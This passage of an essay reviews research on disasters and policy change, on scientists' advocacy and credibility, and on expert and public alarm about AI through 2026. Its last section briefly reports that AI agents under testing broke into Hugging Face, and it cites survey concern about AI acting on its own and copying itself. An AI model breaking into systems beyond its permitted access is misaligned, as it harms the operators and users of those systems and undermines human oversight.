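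In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) had 1,451 Americans choose repeatedly between options that differed in the bonus they paid and the carbon emissions they caused. The emissions were real because the researchers traded emission certificates to match the choices. Democrats' odds of making the pro-climate choice were 2.06 times those of Republicans, so if Republicans made it half the time, Democrats would make it about 67 percent of the time. Extreme weather in a participant's county during the previous 30 days did not detectably change the gap between the parties.

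Disasters do not seem to change climate policy directly either. *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (Grossmann, 2023) reports that the political scientist Sam Rowan found no sign that disasters or temperature shocks led to climate reforms at any level of government. This is not very surprising, since a town that has just flooded can protect itself with a wall, while a carbon tax would do almost nothing to prevent its next flood.

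### The French heat wave of 2003

In the first half of August 2003, extreme heat killed more than 14,800 people in France. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) puts the death toll across Europe at about 35,000. Few peacetime disasters in a rich country have killed so many people, yet for the first week hardly anyone realized it was happening. Most of the victims were old, and many lived alone.

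Emergency doctors and undertakers noticed the deaths first. On August 10 Patrick Pelloux, who led a union of emergency doctors, said on television that heat had killed about 50 people in the Paris region in four days. Health officials played this down. The next evening the health minister, Jean-François Mattei, appeared on the news from his holiday home, wearing a polo shirt, and said the situation was under control.

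In 2005 Marc Poumadère and colleagues described the heat wave as a strongly attenuated risk that suddenly became an amplified one. France had no plan for heat, although heat waves kill more people in rich countries than any other natural hazard. Most French people associated hot August weather with holidays, and the death of a frail woman of 85 did not look like part of a disaster. The heat wave therefore met Birkland's definition only after the deaths were added up.

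Outrage followed, and the head of the national health directorate resigned. According to People and Planet, the health ministry announced money for hospital beds and staff and a new focus on care for the elderly. From 2004 a national plan provided heat alerts and local registers of isolated people. Another severe heat wave in July 2006 killed about 2,000 people. Anne Fouillet and colleagues estimated that the same temperatures would have killed about 6,400 if the relationship between heat and deaths had been the same as before 2003. The official plan does not explain the whole difference, since families also knew by then to check on their grandparents.

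The effect on climate policy is much harder to find. Scientists could not immediately say how far greenhouse gases were responsible. Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004) quotes the first formal answer, which Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published in December 2004, 16 months after the deaths. They considered it a badly posed question whether climate change had simply caused the heat wave, and estimated how far it had changed the odds. If $P_1$ is the chance of such a summer in the actual climate and $P_0$ the chance without human influence, the share of the risk that human influence accounts for is

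$$\text{FAR} = 1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

They were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, so at least half of the risk was attributable to it. ClimateChangePost's *Climate change caused 70% of heat-related casualties in Paris* reports a 2016 study's estimate that human influence accounted for about 24 of the 34 heat deaths per 100,000 people in Paris that summer, but only 1 of 4.5 in London.

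By then the French had long settled on another explanation, that families and the state had neglected old people. In 2005 France did adopt a target of cutting its emissions by three-quarters by 2050, but the prime minister had announced it six months before the heat wave.

### Four conditions

The ozone hole led to a treaty on the gases that caused it, while the French heat wave led to better care in hot weather. Four conditions, drawn mostly from the work of Downs, Kingdon and Birkland, help explain such differences: whether people could trace the event to the hazard, whether a remedy was ready, whether an organized group used the event, and whether the cost was bearable. The table applies them to the main cases and counts the French heat wave twice.

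| Event | Traceable | Remedy ready | Organized group | Bearable cost | What changed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watras house, 1984 | Yes | Unreliable at first | EPA, but few citizens | Usually, though owners paid | Official priority since 1986; public concern still low in 1990 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Disputed until 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Concern for several years; law from 1987 to the present |
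| US heat and Hansen's testimony, 1988 | Only as changed odds | No | Yes, on both sides | Disputed | Lasting awareness; unstable concern; no national cap on emissions |
| Hospital MRSA in England, early 2000s | Yes | Yes | Newspapers and the opposition | Yes | Political priority for several years; infections halved by 2008 |
| French heat wave, 2003, as a health hazard | Yes | Yes | Emergency doctors | Yes | Heat plans from 2004 to the present |
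| French heat wave, 2003, as climate change | Not for 16 months | No | Weak | Disputed | Little clear change |
| Untreatable infection in Nevada, 2016 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | News coverage for a few days |
| COVID-19, as a warning about the next pandemic | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but who pays is in dispute | Priority for about two years; a treaty not yet in force |

The effect of a sudden event seems to depend mostly on whether a remedy is ready and affordable. Events that met both conditions led to lasting changes, while those that met neither mostly attracted attention. Certainty about the cause mattered less, since diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol while experts still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole.

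The Watras house is an awkward case because nobody doubted where the radioactivity came from and repairs soon improved, but each household had to find its own radon problem and pay to fix it. A campaign therefore had no single decision to demand. In 1988 Congress set a long-term goal of making indoor air as free of radon as the air outside, but did not require homeowners to test.

COVID-19 is more direct evidence against the four conditions. Preparedness was cheap and specialists had plans ready, yet Congress never approved the largest of them. Even when a country can afford a measure, its politicians may choose to spend the money on other things.

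Eight rows are also too few to separate the effects of the four conditions. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and several entries are neither yes nor no. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each event turned out, and may be tempted to call a cost bearable because people ended up bearing it. A fair test would rate new events in their first weeks, before anyone knows the result.

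### Wrong lessons, divided publics and quiet change

People can also learn the wrong thing from an event. SARS encouraged the belief that isolating the sick would stop the next coronavirus. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved its disaster agency into a department created to fight terrorism, and 12 of the 15 scenarios it used for national planning were attacks. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people. South Korea did better after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. It changed the law to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and in 2020 it authorized a COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first case.

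Other events divide people. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) suggests that extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who already worry about the climate, while those who don't may misperceive it or blame something else. COVID-19 divided Americans by party within months. Duration may matter, because an oil spill is over before most politicians have taken a position on it, but during a pandemic they have years to tell their supporters what it means.

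Some gaps close without any disaster, as when American shoppers gave up CFC sprays. Smoking is a larger example. It causes no sudden disaster because its victims die one at a time, decades after their first cigarette. In 1958 only 44 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking causes cancer. By 1968, after the surgeon general's report of 1964 and years of publicity, 78 percent did. Behavior changed more slowly. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and a quarter still smoked in 1990.

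## What scientists risk when they campaign

Scientists who campaign about slow hazards hope that years of publicity will persuade people, as it did with smoking. Many also fear that they will lose the public's trust by campaigning, and without that trust their warnings would do little good.

### Effective or honest

In 1989, Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who spent much of his career explaining global warming to the public, described a "double ethical bind" to the magazine *Discover*. He said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want to prevent harm, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. Interviews leave little time for doubts, so scientists end up offering "scary scenarios" and saying little about their doubts. Schneider said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being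 honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

Critics quoted the passage as a confession, usually without its last sentence. In the March 1996 issue of APS News, a newsletter for physicists, Julian Simon, the economist who won the bet against Ehrlich, attributed to Schneider a line about "stretching the truth" that Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake only after the issue was in print. In his reply, Schneider (1996) said he had been complaining about sound bites. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and longer articles and books where people could look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that science can address what might happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do about it depends on values.

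Schneider was right that he had been misquoted. His original remark is harder to defend, because talk of a balance implies that a scientist might give up some honesty for influence. His remedies help only those who read past the headline. One loose sentence can also do a scientist lasting harm, and critics were still using his against him in 2010, the year he died.

### Advocates and honest brokers

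Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, worried more about how scientists present policy choices than about how they describe their doubts. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarizes the argument of his 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to one. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen them, like a travel website that lists the available flights without recommending any. Pielke also describes the pure scientist, who stays out of policy, and the science arbiter, who answers decision makers' factual questions.

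Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy. He objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. By this standard, Molina and Rowland did nothing wrong in 1974 when they openly called for a ban on CFC sprays. A chemist who said the science required a ban would have been a stealth advocate, because chemistry cannot determine how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent a case of skin cancer.

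The right role depends on the situation. Pielke says that an expert who sees a tornado coming should behave differently from one who advises on abortion law. Few people would object to a meteorologist who tells them to take shelter. Hazards such as climate change fall in between, since almost everyone wants to avoid the harm but people disagree about who should pay. Pielke admits that it is hard for one person to be an honest broker on a contested issue. He thinks committees do it best, but committees may have a bias of their own.

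### Scientists who say too little

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate their findings. Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. The researchers called this "erring on the side of least drama".

Much of their evidence comes from comparing IPCC reports with later measurements. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year. In 2007 the panel projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. That range left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the available models could not simulate it reliably. The panel noted the omission, but a reader who saw only the numbers would have missed it. Soon afterward, individual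 scientists published estimates as high as 2 meters.

Scientists also have practical reasons to be cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, after its aircraft had found high levels of chlorine monoxide. The late winter was warmer than expected, too few polar clouds formed, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. A comparable Arctic hole appeared in 2011. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist, told Brysse's team that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who had led the 1995 IPCC chapter on human influence, made later authors more careful.

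Low projections do not prove that scientists were reluctant to alarm people, because poor ice models alone could have produced them. The record is also mixed, since a comparison by Pielke, which Brysse and colleagues cite, found that the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred. The best evidence about motive comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses about many climate outcomes were worse than the figures in the reports. This is one person's impression, but he had seen how such assessments work.

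The complaints about exaggeration and understatement can both be right, since they mostly concern different kinds of statement. Schneider was talking about interviews, while Brysse and colleagues studied reports that many scientists had to agree on. Individual scientists may therefore exaggerate a hazard in the news while official assessments understate it.

### Experiments on advocacy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. Each then read one Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given. In some versions of the post he only described new evidence, while in others he discussed several policies, called for action in general or supported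 a particular policy.

Wilson seemed about as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal power plants as when he described evidence. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. This suggests that people find a scientist less credible for recommending something they dislike, rather than for making any recommendation at all. If so, scientists lose the most credibility when they advocate policies on which they disagree most with the public.

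The test was mild, since participants never saw the interview itself and rated every post as more scientific than political, as a member of the research team notes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* Conservatives found Wilson less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated anything. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

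People also tend to approve of advocacy when pollsters ask about it directly. For a 2021 study, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people, and 74 percent of the Americans and 70 percent of the Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Respondents considered a scientist who did so less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. In 2025 her team published a 68-country survey that found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 out of 5. Fifty-four percent of respondents supported advocacy by scientists and 20 percent opposed it. In the United States, people who trusted science were much more likely to support it, but this link was weaker or reversed elsewhere.

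Scientists' private behavior can matter more than their opinions. In two online experiments published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues told participants about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. They found him much less credible if he had a large carbon footprint, and were less inclined to follow his advice. The effect was large even among participants who thought climate change was important.

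Attari's result makes a recent Dutch experiment harder to interpret. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, had 996 people read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor slightly more credible when he urged everyone to remove their tiles than when he only gave the facts. But in the advocacy version he also said he had removed his own, so readers may have been rewarding him for following his own advice. The advocacy did not make readers more inclined to change their gardens. People with little concern about climate change also responded less favorably to it than others did, even on a subject as uncontroversial as garden tiles.

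### Protests and endorsements

Protest is riskier than advice, and two recent American experiments disagree about how risky. For *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron had 2,856 people read a news story about a protest against offshore drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Alex Fraser, endorsed it or took part, and in others the story mentioned no such scientist. The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor:

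$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

For trust in environmental scientists in general, this figure was 38, which is strong evidence that Fraser's involvement made no difference. For trust in Fraser himself, it was only 1.85, which is almost no evidence either way. That comparison was also between joining the protest and endorsing it, so it cannot show how much trust he would have kept by staying silent. His involvement did not turn readers against drilling or lead them to donate more to environmental groups. Many may hardly have noticed him, since only 29 percent of those who read about a scientist's involvement mentioned it when they summarized the story.

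*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that activism can damage a scientist's credibility. Each participant rated two environmental scientists. In the first experiment, 491 people rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures and interviews, but equally persuasive. In the second, with 636 people, police had recently arrested one scientist for trying to block a train, while the other only taught and did research. The table gives the average ratings.

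| | Arrested at a protest | Taught and did research |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the scientist's findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Trust in others in the same field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |
| Participant's intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 |

Even the arrested scientist scored well above the midpoint of each scale. The loss was greatest among people who trusted science less, did less for the environment or leaned to the right, and these are the people campaigners most need to persuade.

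The design probably exaggerates the loss of credibility, because people who rate two scientists in a row will notice how they differ. The scientist who wasn't an activist was also described as openly answering questions and providing "evidence-based information", which would make anyone sound more credible. In the first experiment, the activist said there was no strong divide between the research and the activism, while the other scientist claimed to be neutral. Participants may have objected to mixing the two more than to the rallies, which would support Pielke's advice to keep the roles distinct.

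Supporting a political party seems to damage trust in scientists more than supporting a policy does. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following year, Floyd Zhang recruited more than 4,000 Americans and told a randomly chosen group of them about the endorsement. His results, published in 2023, showed that Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's view of the candidates. Thürmer and colleagues describe a similar division in surveys taken before and after the 2017 March for Science, with liberals coming to think better of scientists and conservatives worse.

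*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the effects depend on the advocate, the audience, the method and the political setting. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* describes the effects as modest in either direction. That seems a fair summary for policies, though Zhang's result for Trump supporters was larger. Scientists may also lose standing with their colleagues, which experiments on the public cannot measure. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes this worry.

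### Crying wolf

Scientists can lose credibility without campaigning if they issue warnings that prove wrong. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences, such as the storm's strength, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people in an area whose ratio was one standard deviation above average. People in places with many false alarms probably take shelter less often, although the study counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings.

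If forecasters issued fewer tornado warnings, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that the two effects on deaths roughly cancel.

In a 2015 study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. When the advice produced many false alarms, people followed it less and made worse decisions, though a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more, and also made them more willing to follow the advice. In this setting, at least, being honest about uncertainty made a warning more effective, so Schneider's two aims did not conflict.

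The rule for the 1976 swine flu vaccine, $p > C/L$, compares a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent, but it leaves out lost credibility. Let $D$ be the future harm from people ignoring later warnings after a false alarm. Acting on a warning is then worthwhile if $pL > C + (1-p)D$, or

$$p > \frac{C + D}{L + D}$$

If the swine flu false alarm did as much harm to later warnings as the whole program cost, the threshold of 2 to 3.5 percent would roughly double. This harm is therefore a reason to be more selective about warnings, but a weak reason to keep quiet about a disaster that has a 10 percent chance of happening. Nobody has measured the harm, $D$, for a pandemic, and it could be much larger.

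The advocacy experiments measure how people react to one or two messages within minutes, so they can't provide that number. The tornado study covers years of repeated warnings, and the harm it found was loss of life. A scientist could lose almost no credibility with each public statement and still lose a great deal over a career, especially if the predictions fail. When a hazard develops slowly, the record may also be less clear, since few people remember in 2026 exactly what a scientist predicted in 2006. Those who do remember may blame the whole field, as critics do when they cite the famines Ehrlich predicted to dispute later environmental warnings.

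None of these experiments tested a warning of human extinction. Such a warning sounds more dramatic than anything Dave Wilson posted, and the people who issue it can never build a record of being right. The experiments also didn't include a speaker who profits from the hazard. Such a speaker's warning might be unusually convincing because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, or it might look like a sales pitch. When DuPont endorsed limits on CFCs in 1986, some Europeans suspected that it already had substitutes to sell.

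## Expert and public alarm about AI, 2014 to 2026

Leaders of the AI industry began warning about their own product much sooner than DuPont, which endorsed limits on CFCs only after a decade of resistance. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

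Those signatures don't show that AI experts in general are more alarmed than the public. Survey results conflict, depending on who counts as an expert and whether the questions are about AI in general or about catastrophe.

### Who counts as an AI expert

Engineers who build the leading models know best what those models can do, but many own shares in the companies that sell them. Academic AI researchers are more independent, though few study how AI could cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers do study it, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. Social scientists usually know more about how governments and workers respond to new technology, but less about the technology itself. Superforecasters have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, but mostly on political and economic questions with answers a year or two away. Nobody in these groups has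 had feedback on predictions of human extinction, and experts seldom judge well without feedback.

Expert estimates of AI risk can vary greatly depending on which group is surveyed. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Attendees of conferences on human-level AI gave an average chance of 24 percent that such machines would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity, while 29 of the most cited researchers in the field gave an average of 8 percent.

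Experts' views also differ by employer. In a 2024 survey, 60 percent of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

### Early warnings

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue aims that conflict with human survival and might be impossible to stop. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Many people who worked on AI disagreed. Andrew Ng, who then led research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

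Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research organization, has surveyed AI researchers four times since then, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first survey, the median estimate among 352 researchers was a 5 percent chance that human-level machines would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, and 12 percent expected an extremely bad effect, possibly extinction. These results don't suggest that the public was much calmer than the researchers, though most of the Americans surveyed had probably never thought about the question before.

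Grace's 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer to the survey's broadest question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Another group, asked only about disasters in which people lose control of AI, gave a median answer of 10 percent. One cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so researchers' answers to such questions evidently depend on the wording.

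Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace's team invited had replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If the researchers who did not reply were only half as likely to give such a high number, the share in the whole field would still be above a fifth, a much larger minority than the debate of 2015 suggested.

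### The extinction statement and its effect

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, appeared in November 2022 and made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. The following March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He signed the extinction statement at the end of that month.

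Americans mostly agreed with the statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 voters endorsed it in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. But polls showed no lasting rise in worry. In April, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults had told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov found 43 percent in November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey in which the figure was 36 percent by the end of 2024. The April poll came less than two weeks after the letter about a pause, however, so it may already have included some of that year's alarm.

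A longer argument can change the minds of people who choose to listen to it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that expects advanced AI to kill everyone, spoke at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, a physicist, raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 audience members before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so its starting estimate is weak evidence of what other people think. In 2024 only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the 2023 statement.

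Some critics of the statement, including researchers who study discrimination by algorithms, argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

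The COVID-19 studies similarly found that worry about the pandemic did not reduce worry about the climate, although it did reduce attention to it. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not attention, so a version of the critics' complaint could still hold for journalists and legislators, whose time is limited.

### The usual gap in attitudes to AI

The public is more worried than experts about AI in general. In 2024 Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 experts who had written or presented AI research. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 51 percent of the public but only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Eleven percent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 percent of the experts.

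Few of Pew's experts were women, but this explains very little of the gap between experts and the public, even though women were more worried than men in both groups. Among the experts, 11 percent of men and 24 percent of women were more concerned than excited. If half the experts had been women, the overall share would have risen from 15 to about 18 percent.

The gap between the public and experts was widest over money and work, with 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of experts highly worried about AI eliminating jobs. Similar shares, 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of experts, were highly worried that people would get inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly worried about bias. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that more experts (61 percent) than members of the public (50 percent) expected AI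 to harm elections.

A German study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked about 1,100 residents and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 scenarios, on subjects from health care to warfare. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen, less risky and more useful. The researchers also estimated how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgment:

$$\text{value} = a + b\times\text{benefit} - r\times\text{risk}$$

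When judging a scenario, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit. So the two groups disagreed about more than facts, because an expert and a layperson who saw the same risk and benefit in a scenario would still have tended to judge it differently.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a gap in the same direction on several subjects. For example, 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent. But Loakman and Lin recruited their 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public through university mailing lists, Reddit, and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's surveys. Such a convenience sample may show the direction of a gap but does not reliably measure its size.

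### When the question is catastrophe

Surveys about catastrophe have produced different results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. Members of the public also estimated the same risks in a survey.

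| Who | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Members of the public, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
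| Audience at Harvard, before the talk, March 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | about 50% |

The public's 2 percent and the specialists' 3 percent are the closest thing to a direct comparison about extinction, and they are almost the same. But the public's answers to such questions depend heavily on how the question is asked. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but less than one in 10 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of very rare events.

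The specialists in the tournament were also unusual. Forty-two percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The movement gives a good deal of attention to extinction risk. The gap between the specialists and the superforecasters is far larger than the gap between the specialists and the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), all three groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

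Although the public was less likely than experts to expect a disaster from AI, it was also less optimistic about AI in general. In the same panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

One explanation is that the public expects less from the technology. The chance of a disaster caused by powerful AI is roughly

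$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

and someone who puts the first number low can put the second one high without expecting a disaster. On a scale of technological importance where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8, experts expected AI to average 8.06 by 2040 and the public 7.25. The British public's forecasts for COVID-19 were similar, too high for its deadliness and too low for its spread.

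Pew's 2024 survey seems to contradict LEAP, because 35 percent of the public and only 20 percent of experts thought AI was very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. But Pew did not define major harm, and people who fear unemployment may have counted it. An airliner crash could exceed LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, so an expert could expect such an event and still be enthusiastic about AI. LEAP's public sample also consists largely of unusually engaged volunteers, whom the institute weights to match the population.

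For a much larger disaster, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years because of AI, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In an earlier survey they had put the chance of slow progress at 28 percent and of rapid progress at 23 percent, on average. If the risk under moderate progress, $m$, lies somewhere between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk is

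$$0.28 \times 2\% + 0.49 \times m + 0.23 \times 10\% \approx 4\% \text{ to } 8\%$$

This calculation mixes medians with averages, and critics have questioned how the institute worded its question about the three scenarios. It still suggests that a typical expert on the panel sees a risk of a few percent, as in Grace's surveys.

Other experts are much more alarmed about the near future. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning in between. On average, the experts saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 separate risks if nobody took extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or copying itself. If 18 risks each had an independent chance of exactly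 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The risks overlap a good deal, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the true total would be lower. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and some experts may have had the financial threshold in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

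### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. In September several people resigned from AI companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

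Polls followed within weeks. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed rather than stopped. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll the same day in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

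These figures are high, but they do not show how much the summer's events changed people's opinions, because measuring that requires asking the same question before and after the events.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Bentley–Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% in 2025 | nearly 40% in 2026 |
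| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |
| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

Only the Quinnipiac series has a reading from just before the summer, and it did not rise. The large increase had come earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported it in March and linked it to fears about jobs and education. But the question concerns daily life, and someone could become more afraid of rogue AI agents without expecting them to harm their daily life.

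The Bentley–Gallup figure, reported by Semafor, is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Gallup's figure was 40 percent in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and the increase returned it to that level.

Even after the break-in, 52 percent of the people Quinnipiac polled were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 percent were more concerned about the agents.

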